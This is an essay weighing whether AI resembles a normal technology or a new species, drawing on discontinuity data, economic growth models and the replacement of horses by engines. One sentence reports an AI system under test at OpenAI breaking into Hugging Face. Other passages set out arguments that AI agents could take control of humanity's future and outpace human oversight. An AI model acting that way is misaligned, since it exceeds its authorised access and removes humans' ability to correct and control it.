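# Is AI More Like a New Technology or a New Species? Discontinuity and the Argument from Human Evolution

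## AI as a new tool and AI as a new species

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do mental work, such as writing, planning or solving mathematical problems. People who try to predict how AI will affect the world usually look for a precedent. Some compare it to earlier technologies, such as electricity, the internet or the car that replaced the horse. Others think no invention is a good guide, and compare AI to the arrival of humans among the other animals. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) frames the matter as a question of whether AI is normal.

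Thompson's question contains two others, which have separate answers. One is how fast AI will change, and whether it will change steadily or in jumps. The other is whether AI is an instrument that stays under human control or a new kind of capable agent. Someone can consistently expect a new species to arrive slowly, or a tool to improve suddenly.

### What today's AI systems are

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, explained them in a WBUR radio interview, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025). A computer simulates a large number of connected neurons, and the network learns as the connections grow stronger or weaker. Hinton said the hard part was working out which connections to strengthen and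 which to weaken.

To solve this, developers start with random connection strengths and have the network predict the next word in a stretch of text. A program compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts each connection slightly to make that word more likely. This process repeats over an enormous quantity of text. Mustafa Suleyman (2024), the chief executive of Microsoft AI, said in a TED talk that a person who read day and night for a lifetime would get through about eight billion words, while the most advanced models of that year processed more than eight trillion in a month of training.

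After this stage, developers usually train the model further on tasks, rewarding answers that human raters prefer or results that pass an automated check, such as code that runs. Engineers choose the data, the network design and the rewards, but nobody writes the rules by which the finished model answers. Engineers find out what the model can do by testing it.

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps. Developers connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and let it work in a loop, in which it selects an action, receives the result and selects the next one. Agents can already work in groups and without step-by-step direction. For example, CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (September 2026) cites the recent case in which an AI system under test at OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging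 Face.

Software also differs from any animal in how it passes on what it has learned. Unlike people, who cannot send each other a copy of a skill, ten thousand copies of a neural network can each have different experiences and share the results at once, as Hinton points out in The Conversation's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says AI is a new form of intelligence*.

### The normal-technology view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, named the first view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They object that hopeful and fearful forecasters alike tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species, a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity". (A superintelligent system would far outperform people at practically every mental task.) They see AI as "a tool that we can and should remain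 in control of".

They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to matter on that scale. In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they concede that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title if it had made the contrast with the superintelligence view clear enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase to claim that AI is a tool today, that it will remain one for as far ahead as anyone can usefully plan, and that people should treat it as one. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, because firms and institutions have to build products around a new method and then reorganise their work. Many of their critics more or less accept that AI is a tool today but doubt these predictions.

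In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capability, meaning what AI systems can do when tested, keeps rising fast. They state plainly that they are not forecasting that AI itself will stop improving. In the original essay they write that "sudden improvements in AI methods are certainly possible", but they reject a fast takeoff, in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time. In the guide they also separate their case about the economy from their case about safety, where they argue that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right values. They say the two cases share few premises, so a reader may accept one without the other.

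It is less settled how far the view depends on steady progress. The 2025 guide claims that the framework would hold even if AI systems began to improve their own capabilities. In July 2026, in a keynote to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". A discontinuity is an advance that puts some measure well above what its past trend predicted. An example he gave was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI in turn. Both sides can look for such an advance, though Narayanan does not think one is close. According to his slides, the next part of the talk explained why he was "not losing sleep" over self-improvement.

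### The new-species view

The comparison with human origins is older than any of these systems. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that the world was "on the edge of change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". He expected the cause to be the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, whether in a computer, a network, people closely joined to machines or improved human brains. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

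Vinge chose that precedent because humans can picture the world in their heads and test possibilities there, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Other animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests a new trait only when animals live or die with it. Vinge thought a machine that ran mental trials much faster than humans do would take the world into a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

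Vinge was also building on the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had observed in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first such machine to be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought Good had passed over the most disturbing consequence, which was that people could not keep such a machine as their tool any more than a rabbit or a chimpanzee can keep a person as one.

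Vinge thought of superhuman intelligence as more than speed. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would ever produce a human insight. He was most interested in intelligence that would differ from ours in some deeper way, though he admitted this difference was hard to describe.

Suleyman made the same comparison in a 2024 talk but used it quite differently. His six-year-old nephew had asked him what an AI is. The stock answer was that AI is another general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most of the economy, "like printing or steam", but Suleyman no longer thought this was enough. He said that tools are entirely subject to human control, while AI systems hold conversations, remember, form rudimentary plans and can act on their own if people let them. He proposed thinking of AI as "something like a new digital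 species", though he told the audience not to take this too literally. He wanted the metaphor to make people ask what limits to set and which systems to build at all. By the end of the talk he had dropped it, saying that AI distils everything humanity has made and in that sense "isn't a new species at all".

After the talk, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked Suleyman whether a digital species that could copy itself in nanoseconds might cause a problem within an hour. Suleyman said no. He saw no evidence of anything near an intelligence explosion, and thought AI systems would gain the ability to replicate themselves only if engineers designed it in, which he advised them not to do. Suleyman, the best-known recent proponent of the species comparison, therefore rejects the sudden pace that Vinge attached to it. Chris McKay, in *AI as a "New Digital Species"*, a commentary on the talk, found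 even this milder version evocative but probably premature.

Others have since made the comparison less cautiously. Hinton told the *Guardian*, in an interview that Fakti's *Geoffrey Hinton* summarised in October 2026, that people are creating beings of another species and have only a few years to adapt. A few months earlier, in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, he had said he believes AI systems are already conscious, an opinion most of his field does not share. The new-species view, in the form that matters here, is that advanced AI is best compared to a new kind of capable agent because of what it can do and how it behaves, whether or not it feels anything.

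We also cannot tell from the word "species" who would be in charge. In a September 2026 post that CBS News quotes, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote of "a new artificial species of superintelligences". He wrote that this species would obey a handful of people if the companies succeeded in controlling their systems.

### Two arguments from the rise of humans

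Vinge expected the change to come fast and people to lose their dominant position. He drew both lessons from human origins and treated them as one, but each needs its own argument.

The argument about speed:

1. By the standards of evolution, only a small change separates human brains from the brains of other apes.
2. That small change quickly gave humans vastly more power over the world than any other animal has.
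3. The development of AI resembles human evolution in whatever made so small a change so powerful.
4. Therefore AI could make a similar jump: at some point a small further improvement could quickly produce a vast gain in its power.

The first two premises are about the past, and the third applies them to AI. The conclusion implies that there is a threshold somewhere ahead, past which a small improvement has a much larger effect than the same improvement had before. "Quickly" could mean two things here. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes progress that breaks from its trend from progress that is very fast but continuous, which writers on AI often treat as the same. The argument from human brains is an argument for the first kind.

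The conclusion of the argument from human evolution could be true for other reasons. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, predicts that AI with human-level generality will probably soon lead to superintelligence, and supports this with the history of automation. In the board game Go, programs went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within about a year. This kind of evidence does not depend on any claim about human evolution.

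The argument about stakes:

1. Humans control the fate of other species because humans are more capable than they are.
2. People could build AI systems that are more capable than humans.
3. Greater capability could give such systems the same kind of control over humans that it gave humans over other species.
4. Therefore AI could come to control the fate of humanity, however gradually it arrives.

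Writers on AI risk often call this the "second species" argument. In the first essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reduces it to the claim that artificial general intelligences (AGIs) would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but values it as an aid to intuition, saying that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. His earlier, more exact report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), begins from the same thought, that creating agents much more intelligent than ourselves is "playing with fire", and then sets out a case in six premises.

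The numbered version above shows only what could happen. Predicting what will happen also requires claims about the goals AI systems would have. Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) supplies them in a four-step argument: people will build AI much more intelligent than humans; these systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale, long-term goals; those goals will by default conflict with what people want; and such agents would gain control of humanity's future. Ngo is most confident in the first step and least confident in the second, where he worries that his reasoning relies too heavily on treating AI as if it were human.

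Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the second and third premises of the argument about stakes. They think superintelligence, as usually conceived, is an incoherent idea. They also think many of the limits on an AI system's power come from institutions and the people who deploy it, so better technical design cannot remove them.

The argument about stakes does not depend on a jump. Suppose that AI systems improve by the same modest amount every year for forty years. In the fifth year, people check everything the systems produce. By the twentieth, the systems manage supply chains and run laboratories, and people check only samples of their work. By the fortieth, they do research, trade and plan military defence better than any group of humans, and no human can follow the work well enough to check it. The conclusion of the argument about speed would be false throughout this history, but the premises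 of the argument about stakes could all be true by the end. Similarly, chimpanzees would be in the same position today whether the ancestors of humans drew ahead over ten thousand years or over a million.

A discontinuity could also occur without a second species. A new training method might raise AI's capabilities far above their trend in a single year but leave it a tool, with no aims beyond the task a user sets. The gain in power would then go to whoever owned the tool.

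The speed of AI development still matters because people have more chances to notice and correct a problem over forty years than over one. Ngo lists speed among the factors that decide whether AI agents with conflicting goals would gain control, along with how well people can see what the systems are doing, how tightly people constrain them and how well people cooperate politically.

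## What counts as a discontinuity and how often technologies have had one

People who argue about whether AI progress will be "discontinuous" may have any of four changes in mind:

- A step above trend: some measure suddenly lands far above where its past pointed. It may then carry on at its old pace.
- A lasting change in growth rate: the measure starts to rise faster and goes on rising faster, even if it never jumps.
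- Smooth but very fast progress: each gain follows from the one before, but the gains come so quickly that people have little time to react.
- A change of kind: a different sort of thing takes over the work, as when telegraph cables took over urgent messages from ships.

An argument for one of these is often no argument for the others.

### Steps above a trend

The research group behind AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses "discontinuity" only for a step above trend. The researchers give its size in years of past progress:

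size = (new value − value the trend predicted) ÷ past progress per year

In a worked example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, so the trend predicts 610 today. A new machine reaches 800, which is 190 units above the trend. That much progress would have taken 95 years at the old rate, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. If a measure grows by a constant percentage, the same method applies, but the excess is counted in doublings. For example, if a measure has doubled every ten years and a new machine reaches eight times the predicted value, the machine is three doublings, or thirty years, ahead of the trend.

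A discontinuity's size in years is the advance divided by the past rate of progress, so a slow trend can make a modest advance look enormous. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures ever built, because for thousands of years people had built almost nothing taller than the Egyptian pyramids. It was 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures standing at the time.

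A measure that starts at zero causes a worse problem. The first scooter of a new model takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts leaves these cases out. Its researchers argue that an important first would also produce a jump in some broader measure that people had been improving for years. For example, an AI system that transformed the economy would produce a jump in how well people can turn resources into profit.

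Their example of a real discontinuity is computer chess, where the best program's rating in 2007 was a bit over five years ahead of its trend. A later case study, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, puts the jump at four years and dates it to 2008. Part of the jump came from hardware, because the Swedish association that rates the programs moved some of them to faster computers just as a stronger program, Rybka 3, took the lead. The researchers found no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018, a period that includes IBM's Deep Blue beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A machine can overtake the best human without a discontinuity, because even a smooth trend crosses the human level at some point.

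### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examines how common discontinuities are and covers 38 trends in 21 areas. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have had a discontinuity by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching for abrupt-looking graphs. They then looked for historical data on the most promising cases.

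They found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, including 39 of at least 100 years. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one. Many of the trends were so noisy or sparse that a point far from the trend line was not very surprising, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly broke from an established trend. Ten events produced a jump of more than 100 years that passed this check.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
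|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
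| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

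On average, each trend had one such jump per thousand years, though these jumps made up 14% of the progress in a trend. The researchers chose trends they expected to jump, so they treat their figures as a loose upper limit for technology in general. However, the average also includes many centuries with few records and little progress. Most of the jumps came after 1800, so the modern rate could be higher than one per thousand years.

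Many celebrated inventions are missing from the table. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in deaths from syphilis, partly because an effective but unpleasant drug already existed. AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress in image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Some of the inventions that did cause discontinuities were of little use. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace, who led the survey, describes the *Great Eastern* as a commercial failure that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and never filled its holds. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and worked for about a month. A ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

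These cases fit a pattern in the data, where trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and all other trends averaged 0.7. So a jump in one feature of an AI system would be weaker evidence of a jump in its usefulness than it might seem.

Some of the largest jumps came when a technology passed a threshold it needed to compete at all. Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919 because early planes could not fly that far. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could already reach about 30 miles per hour, which the fastest liners averaged in 1909, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. Planes kept getting faster, and the first to fly the whole way crossed at about four times the speed of the liners. The threshold for missiles was even sharper, because a ballistic missile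 coasts for most of its flight and must reach roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. The first to do so was certain to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump.

AI could have a similar threshold in jobs that need many skills. A self-driving car must be good enough at every part of driving before people let it drive alone, and by then it may be much better than people at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts doubts that this will often cause large jumps, since one technology often replaces another and large jumps are still rare. I think the survey supports the argument somewhat more, because four of the ten clear jumps were in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, where a new technology had to cover the whole distance before its speed counted.

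The ease of copying software is a weaker reason to expect a jump. Developers can run thousands of copies of a good system as soon as they have one, but each copy usually replaces a slightly worse program already in use. AI Impacts concludes that copying may amplify a jump with another cause but is unlikely to create one.

Grace (2018) announced this collection of arguments in *Will AI see sudden progress?* and found none of them very compelling. She added that she was probably missing something, since many people who had thought about the question disagreed. By 2020, the survey had led her to think that large jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not that common.

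### Changes in the rate of growth

Progress on a measure can speed up permanently without getting far ahead of its trend. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 a year afterwards, but the new records came so close together that none was ten years ahead of the long-run trend. The doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 soon after the invention of the printing press.

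Discontinuities often coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends with such changes, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a discontinuity in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a few long periods of exponential growth, each with its own steady rate. He calls these periods growth modes. For comparison, he added the growth of the largest animal brains before humans existed.

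| What grew | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Output of hunting humans | About 224,000 years | About 150-fold |
| Output of farming | About 900 years | About 250-fold |
| Output of industry | About 15 years | About 60-fold |

In his later IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson notes that each switch between these modes took less time than one doubling under the old mode. If another switch followed the pattern of the last two, he expects the world economy would soon double every week to a month. His numbers don't quite give this result, since dividing a 15-year doubling time by 60 and by 250 gives roughly three months and three weeks. The week-to-a-month range fits his preferred 1998 model, in which industry's underlying doubling time is 6.3 years and the economy is still moving towards it. A simpler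 model in the same paper gives doubling times from under three weeks to four years, so the forecast is much less precise than "a week to a month" suggests.

Hanson thinks machines with human-level intelligence are the most likely cause of another switch. About two-thirds of all income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so cheap artificial workers would affect the whole economy, while a breakthrough in farming or energy would affect only a small part of it. He says the machines would only need to do most of the important mental work as well as people do, without being smarter than them.

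Such a switch might be visible in advance. In his model, the new mode begins as a small, fast-growing sector within the old economy. Suppose a sector makes up 1% of the economy and doubles every year while everything else doubles every 15 years. In its first year it adds about one percentage point to overall growth, which would be easy to miss. After about seven years it is as large as the rest of the economy.

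The evidence from the distant past is the weakest part of the argument. Hanson admits in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on animals, foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor". Brain size is also not a measure of economic output, so only two of his switches are between economies.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a different reading of the same history, in which growth sped up as the economy got larger. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimates that world output took about 1,000 years to double after the start of the first century, then 600, then 200, then 100, and only 15 by 1975. This looks more like continual acceleration than a series of switches between growth rates. But the doublings since then have taken 20 years or more, which does not fit continual acceleration, and the accelerating curve that Hanson fitted to the data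 reached infinity in 2004. The data show that the growth rate has changed enormously, but they are not good enough to show whether it changed in a few switches.

### Smooth progress that is very fast

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. Open Philanthropy reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which works out at about 3.7% a year. So even Christiano's slow takeoff includes growth about five times as fast as the average for those years.

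Christiano expects a slow takeoff but, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, still gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies the same test to history, looking for any doubling of world output that came before the economy had ever doubled in four times as long. It finds only two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and a second such doubling probably occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The early records are sparse, and according to a note on the page, the spreadsheet used for the check is temporarily wrong.

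If the finding holds, the rise of farming was a fast takeoff by this standard and the industrial revolution was a slow one. Hanson found a similar contrast by another method. In his model, farming and hunting competed for land and labour, so farming replaced hunting in a sharp transition. Industry and farming made each other more productive, so the transition to industry was gradual.

A slow takeoff could still feel sudden to the people in it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example. Suppose AI can do any work that people do, and its output triples every year. If it starts at about 1% of human output, it reaches about 4% after one year, then 11%, 33%, 100% and, after five years, 300%. Total output grows by about 2% in the first year, then 7%, 20%, 50% and 100%. This counts as a slow takeoff because, with a little growth in human output as well, the economy doubles over the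 first four years before it doubles in one. AI output triples every year throughout, so there is no break in its trend.

Tom Davidson, who models AI takeoff, expects a change of this kind. He predicts that AI will go from being able to do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this with the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the next.

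Christiano's test is an imperfect measure of AI capability because world output also depends on how people use AI. If capability rose steadily but companies kept their best systems in the laboratory and then released them all at once, output could jump and the test would show a fast takeoff. The test could also show a slow takeoff after a jump in capability if firms were slow to adopt AI. Scores on AI benchmarks, some of which have jumped within months, measure capability more directly but are a poor guide to output.

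### Which past cases should count?

Each of these historical arguments compares AI with a group of past cases, which forecasters call a reference class. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long expected a fast takeoff, objects that everyone picks a different class. People who compare AI with ordinary technologies conclude that large jumps are rare. Those who compare it with farming and industry expect the economy to start doubling in weeks, and those who compare it with the first human brains expect a new kind of mind to outpace everything else. Since nobody has a neutral way to choose between the classes, Yudkowsky thinks people should instead reason about what would cause AI to improve.

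The disagreement was already clear in 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed an imaginary company called UberTool. The company claims its tools will soon make it efficient enough to enter and dominate most industries, and Hanson asked what would persuade an investor of this. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal brains or human brains. He would use Hanson's list of great transitions to judge how big a change would have to be, but he didn't think the growth rates of past transitions would predict the next one.

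Hanson defends his use of past transitions by arguing that they are among the few concrete guides anyone has. In IEEE Spectrum he says it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see". He argues that the world economy has so many parts that most improvements average out, and that even fire, writing and computers did not change its basic growth rate. He therefore compares the few innovations that did, which he considers a natural group. He argues that cheap artificial labour would belong to this group because it would affect almost everything people produce.

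I think this partly answers Yudkowsky. Hanson has a causal reason, not just a resemblance, for grouping AI with two earlier economic transitions, but two cases are too few to show how fast the next one would be. A comparison with human brains also needs a causal reason, and Christiano doubts there is one, since evolution was not selecting for abilities such as doing science.

The surveys also measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of their trend, but Hanson reports that no particular technology had much visible effect on world growth between 1950 and 2003. The industrial revolution made the economy grow about 60 times as fast, over a few centuries. A low rate of jumps in individual technologies is therefore weak evidence against a change in the growth of the whole economy.

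### Pace and kind

None of these measures distinguishes a new kind of technology from a better version of an old one. Optical fibre was a new kind of technology, but total bandwidth under the Atlantic stayed on its smooth curve when fibre replaced copper. The 1858 telegraph was also a new kind of technology, and it was more than 2,000 years ahead of its trend. The *Great Eastern* was a sudden leap in size but still a ship, as were the ordinary liners that got slightly faster over eighty years.

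With AI, the disputed change of kind is from tool to agent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to develop gradually and remain a tool, Suleyman pictures a new species arriving gradually, and Vinge expected one to arrive suddenly. UberTool's machines would be tools that arrived suddenly, since the company could take over most industries while its owners still decided what the machines did.

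## What the replacement of horses by engines does and does not show

Steam engines had existed for about two centuries before the number of horses in the United States began to fall. For most of that time, new machines increased the demand for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a 2025 essay by the economist Tim H, describes how this happened in England. A horse towing a canal boat could move about fifty times as much as a horse pulling a cart, but people sent so many more goods that the country needed at least as many horses as before. Railways later ruined the long-distance coach trade. The number of coaches running daily between Liverpool and Manchester fell from twenty-nine in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

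The same thing happened in the United States. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2015) that the number of horses and mules in the country grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, while railways replaced the stagecoach.

### How the horses disappeared

The petrol engine ended this growth, first in the cities. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) cites estimates of 3.45 million horses off farms in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925.

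The number of horses and mules on farms kept rising until 1918, when it peaked at 26.7 million, and then declined over about forty years. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) gives the official counts up to the 1950s. Olmstead and Rhode give the 1960 figure and estimate how much of farms' pulling power came from tractors.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors' share of pulling power |
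|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 88% |
| 1960 | Under 3 million | 97% |

Farmers were slow to replace horses partly because the first tractors were huge and could plough but not weed between rows of growing crops. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor that could do this weeding, and rubber tyres, which arrived in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. *From Horsepower to Tractor Power* (Southeast AgNet, 2026) reports that many farmers were also reluctant to go into debt for a machine. In 1940 only 23% of farms had a tractor, and about four-fifths of those also kept horses or mules.

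Armies replaced horses on their own schedules. The German military used more than a million horses in the Second World War, while US troops used few, according to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*.

### Are people the drivers or the horses?

The comparison with AI can be read in two ways. In one, people are the drivers. Engines replaced horses because they were a better tool, and a man who had driven a team of horses could learn to drive a truck. Real wages and the number of jobs have risen fairly steadily across the industrialised world since the middle of the nineteenth century.

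Even on this reading, the change was hard on many people. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor had reduced the need for farm labour by the equivalent of at least 1.7 million workers, about 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Agriculture employed 25–30% of American workers in the early 1930s and 2–3% fifty years later.

If people are like the horses, the history is much more worrying. Machines improved for a long time without harming horses, and then ended their economic role. The economist Wassily Leontief made this comparison repeatedly. His chapter in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983, reproduced on the blog Fabius Maximus, 2015) explains why people might have been the drivers in the first industrial revolution but could be the horses in the next. Steam and petrol engines replaced muscle,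 but people still had to guide the machines, so employers needed more mental work and paid more for it. Computers take over the mental work as well.

Leontief also explained why lower pay would not save workers' jobs for long. A farmer could delay buying a tractor by feeding his horses fewer oats, but horses need a minimum amount of food, and tractors could keep improving.

Leontief's forecast of rising unemployment failed. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) points out that the US unemployment rate was above 10% when he published a long essay on the subject in September 1982, but fell to 5.5% or lower several times in the following decades. This is good evidence that the computers of those decades were not a general substitute for people. It is weaker evidence about later machines, because anyone who predicted the end of the working horse in 1831, when coach owners feared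 ruin from the railways, would also have been wrong for most of a century. But a forecast is of little use if every failure can be excused as being too early. Applying the comparison with horses to AI therefore requires separate evidence that AI can do the work that was left for people after earlier machines arrived.

### How steady progress can lead to a sudden loss

Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at the AI company Anthropic, thinks he has seen some of this evidence in his own job. *Horses*, a short talk he gave in the summer of 2025 and published that December, argues that machines can improve steadily and still overtake their rivals suddenly. He says that engines got about 20% better every decade for two hundred years, that horses "didn't notice" for the first 120, and that 90% of American horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

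Jones's other example is chess. Computers gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. He says a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and lose 90% ten years later.

In 2024 Jones and other long-serving staff were answering about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. That December, Anthropic's model Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, Jones was getting 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. Demand for answers had grown greatly, but Claude did almost all of the extra work.

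Jones exaggerates the speed of both historical cases. By official counts, the number of horses and mules on farms fell by 59% between 1930 and 1950, and took from 1918 to 1960 to fall by nearly 90%. In chess, a player who scores 90% against an opponent is about 380 Elo points stronger, so going from 90% to 10% means a swing of about 760 points. At 50 points a year, that would take about 15 years, and after ten years the grandmaster's expected score would have fallen only to about 34%. The starting date for chess also looks late, since Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion in 1997.

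AI did quickly replace Jones in answering new employees' questions, but this was one task at one company, and a company that makes AI is likely to adopt it early. Jones himself says that the questions were only part of his job.

Still, his general point is right, and a small example shows why. Suppose farmers have many jobs that either a horse or a machine could do. Using a horse costs between $7 and $13 a job, with the jobs spread evenly across that range. The machine costs $40 a job at first and gets 5% cheaper every year. For each job, farmers choose whichever is cheaper.

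| Year | Cost of the machine per job | Share of jobs done by horses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40.00 | 100% |
| 10 | $23.95 | 100% |
| 22 | $12.94 | 99% |
| 25 | $11.10 | 68% |
| 28 | $9.51 | 42% |
| 31 | $8.16 | 19% |
| 34 | $6.99 | 0% |

In the first 22 years the cost of the machine falls by about two-thirds, and horses lose 1% of the jobs. In the next 12 years the cost falls by less than half, and horses lose the other 99%. The cost follows the same trend throughout, with no discontinuity. Someone who compared the cost of the machine with the cost of a horse could have predicted the change from the start, even though the number of working horses gave no warning until about year 22.

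How sudden the loss is depends partly on how much the jobs differ. If horses cost anywhere from $2 to $18 a job, the change would take about 43 years instead of 12. Real farms differed a great deal. In 1940, tractors supplied 79% of farm pulling power in the Pacific states but only 31% in a group of southern states including Mississippi and Tennessee. Csorba explains that labour was cheap there and that many farmers could not afford a tractor for a small plot of cotton or tobacco.

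The speed of replacement also depends on how fast the machine gets cheaper. If its cost fell by 30% a year instead of 5%, horses in the original example would lose all their jobs in under two years. So if AI costs fall much faster than engine costs did, and AI can do the work, people could have far less time to adjust than the history of horses suggests.

The example leaves out that engines had to be redesigned, not just get cheaper at the same work, before they could replace horses. Steam ploughs were too big for most farm jobs, and the tractor became a full substitute only after engineers had switched to petrol and redesigned it to work among growing crops. A farmer in 1900 could not have used a smooth curve of engine efficiency to predict when any of this would happen.

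### Comparative advantage and the cost of a horse

Many economists think people will keep finding work because of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than anyone else would. Even someone who is worse than a machine at every task will usually be closer to matching it at some tasks than at others, and the two can produce more together if each specialises.

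Tim H uses a horse and a tractor to show the limits of this argument. In a day, the horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and the tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing because it gives up only 5 ton-miles of haulage for each acre it ploughs, while the tractor gives up 10.

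Suppose a farmer has three acres to plough each day and can sell any amount of haulage. If the tractor does all the ploughing, it has time left for 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor has time for 30. The horse is therefore worth 10 ton-miles a day to the farmer.

Now suppose the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep. If haulage sells for 20 cents a ton-mile, the horse brings in $2 a day and the farmer keeps it. If more tractors and trucks push the price down to 10 cents, it brings in only $1, and the farmer is better off without it. The horse's comparative advantage has not changed. Comparative advantage means there is some price at which the horse's work is worth buying, but that price may not cover the cost of keeping it. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) calls the point at which this happened in the United States "peak horse", and asks whether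 there could be a "peak human".

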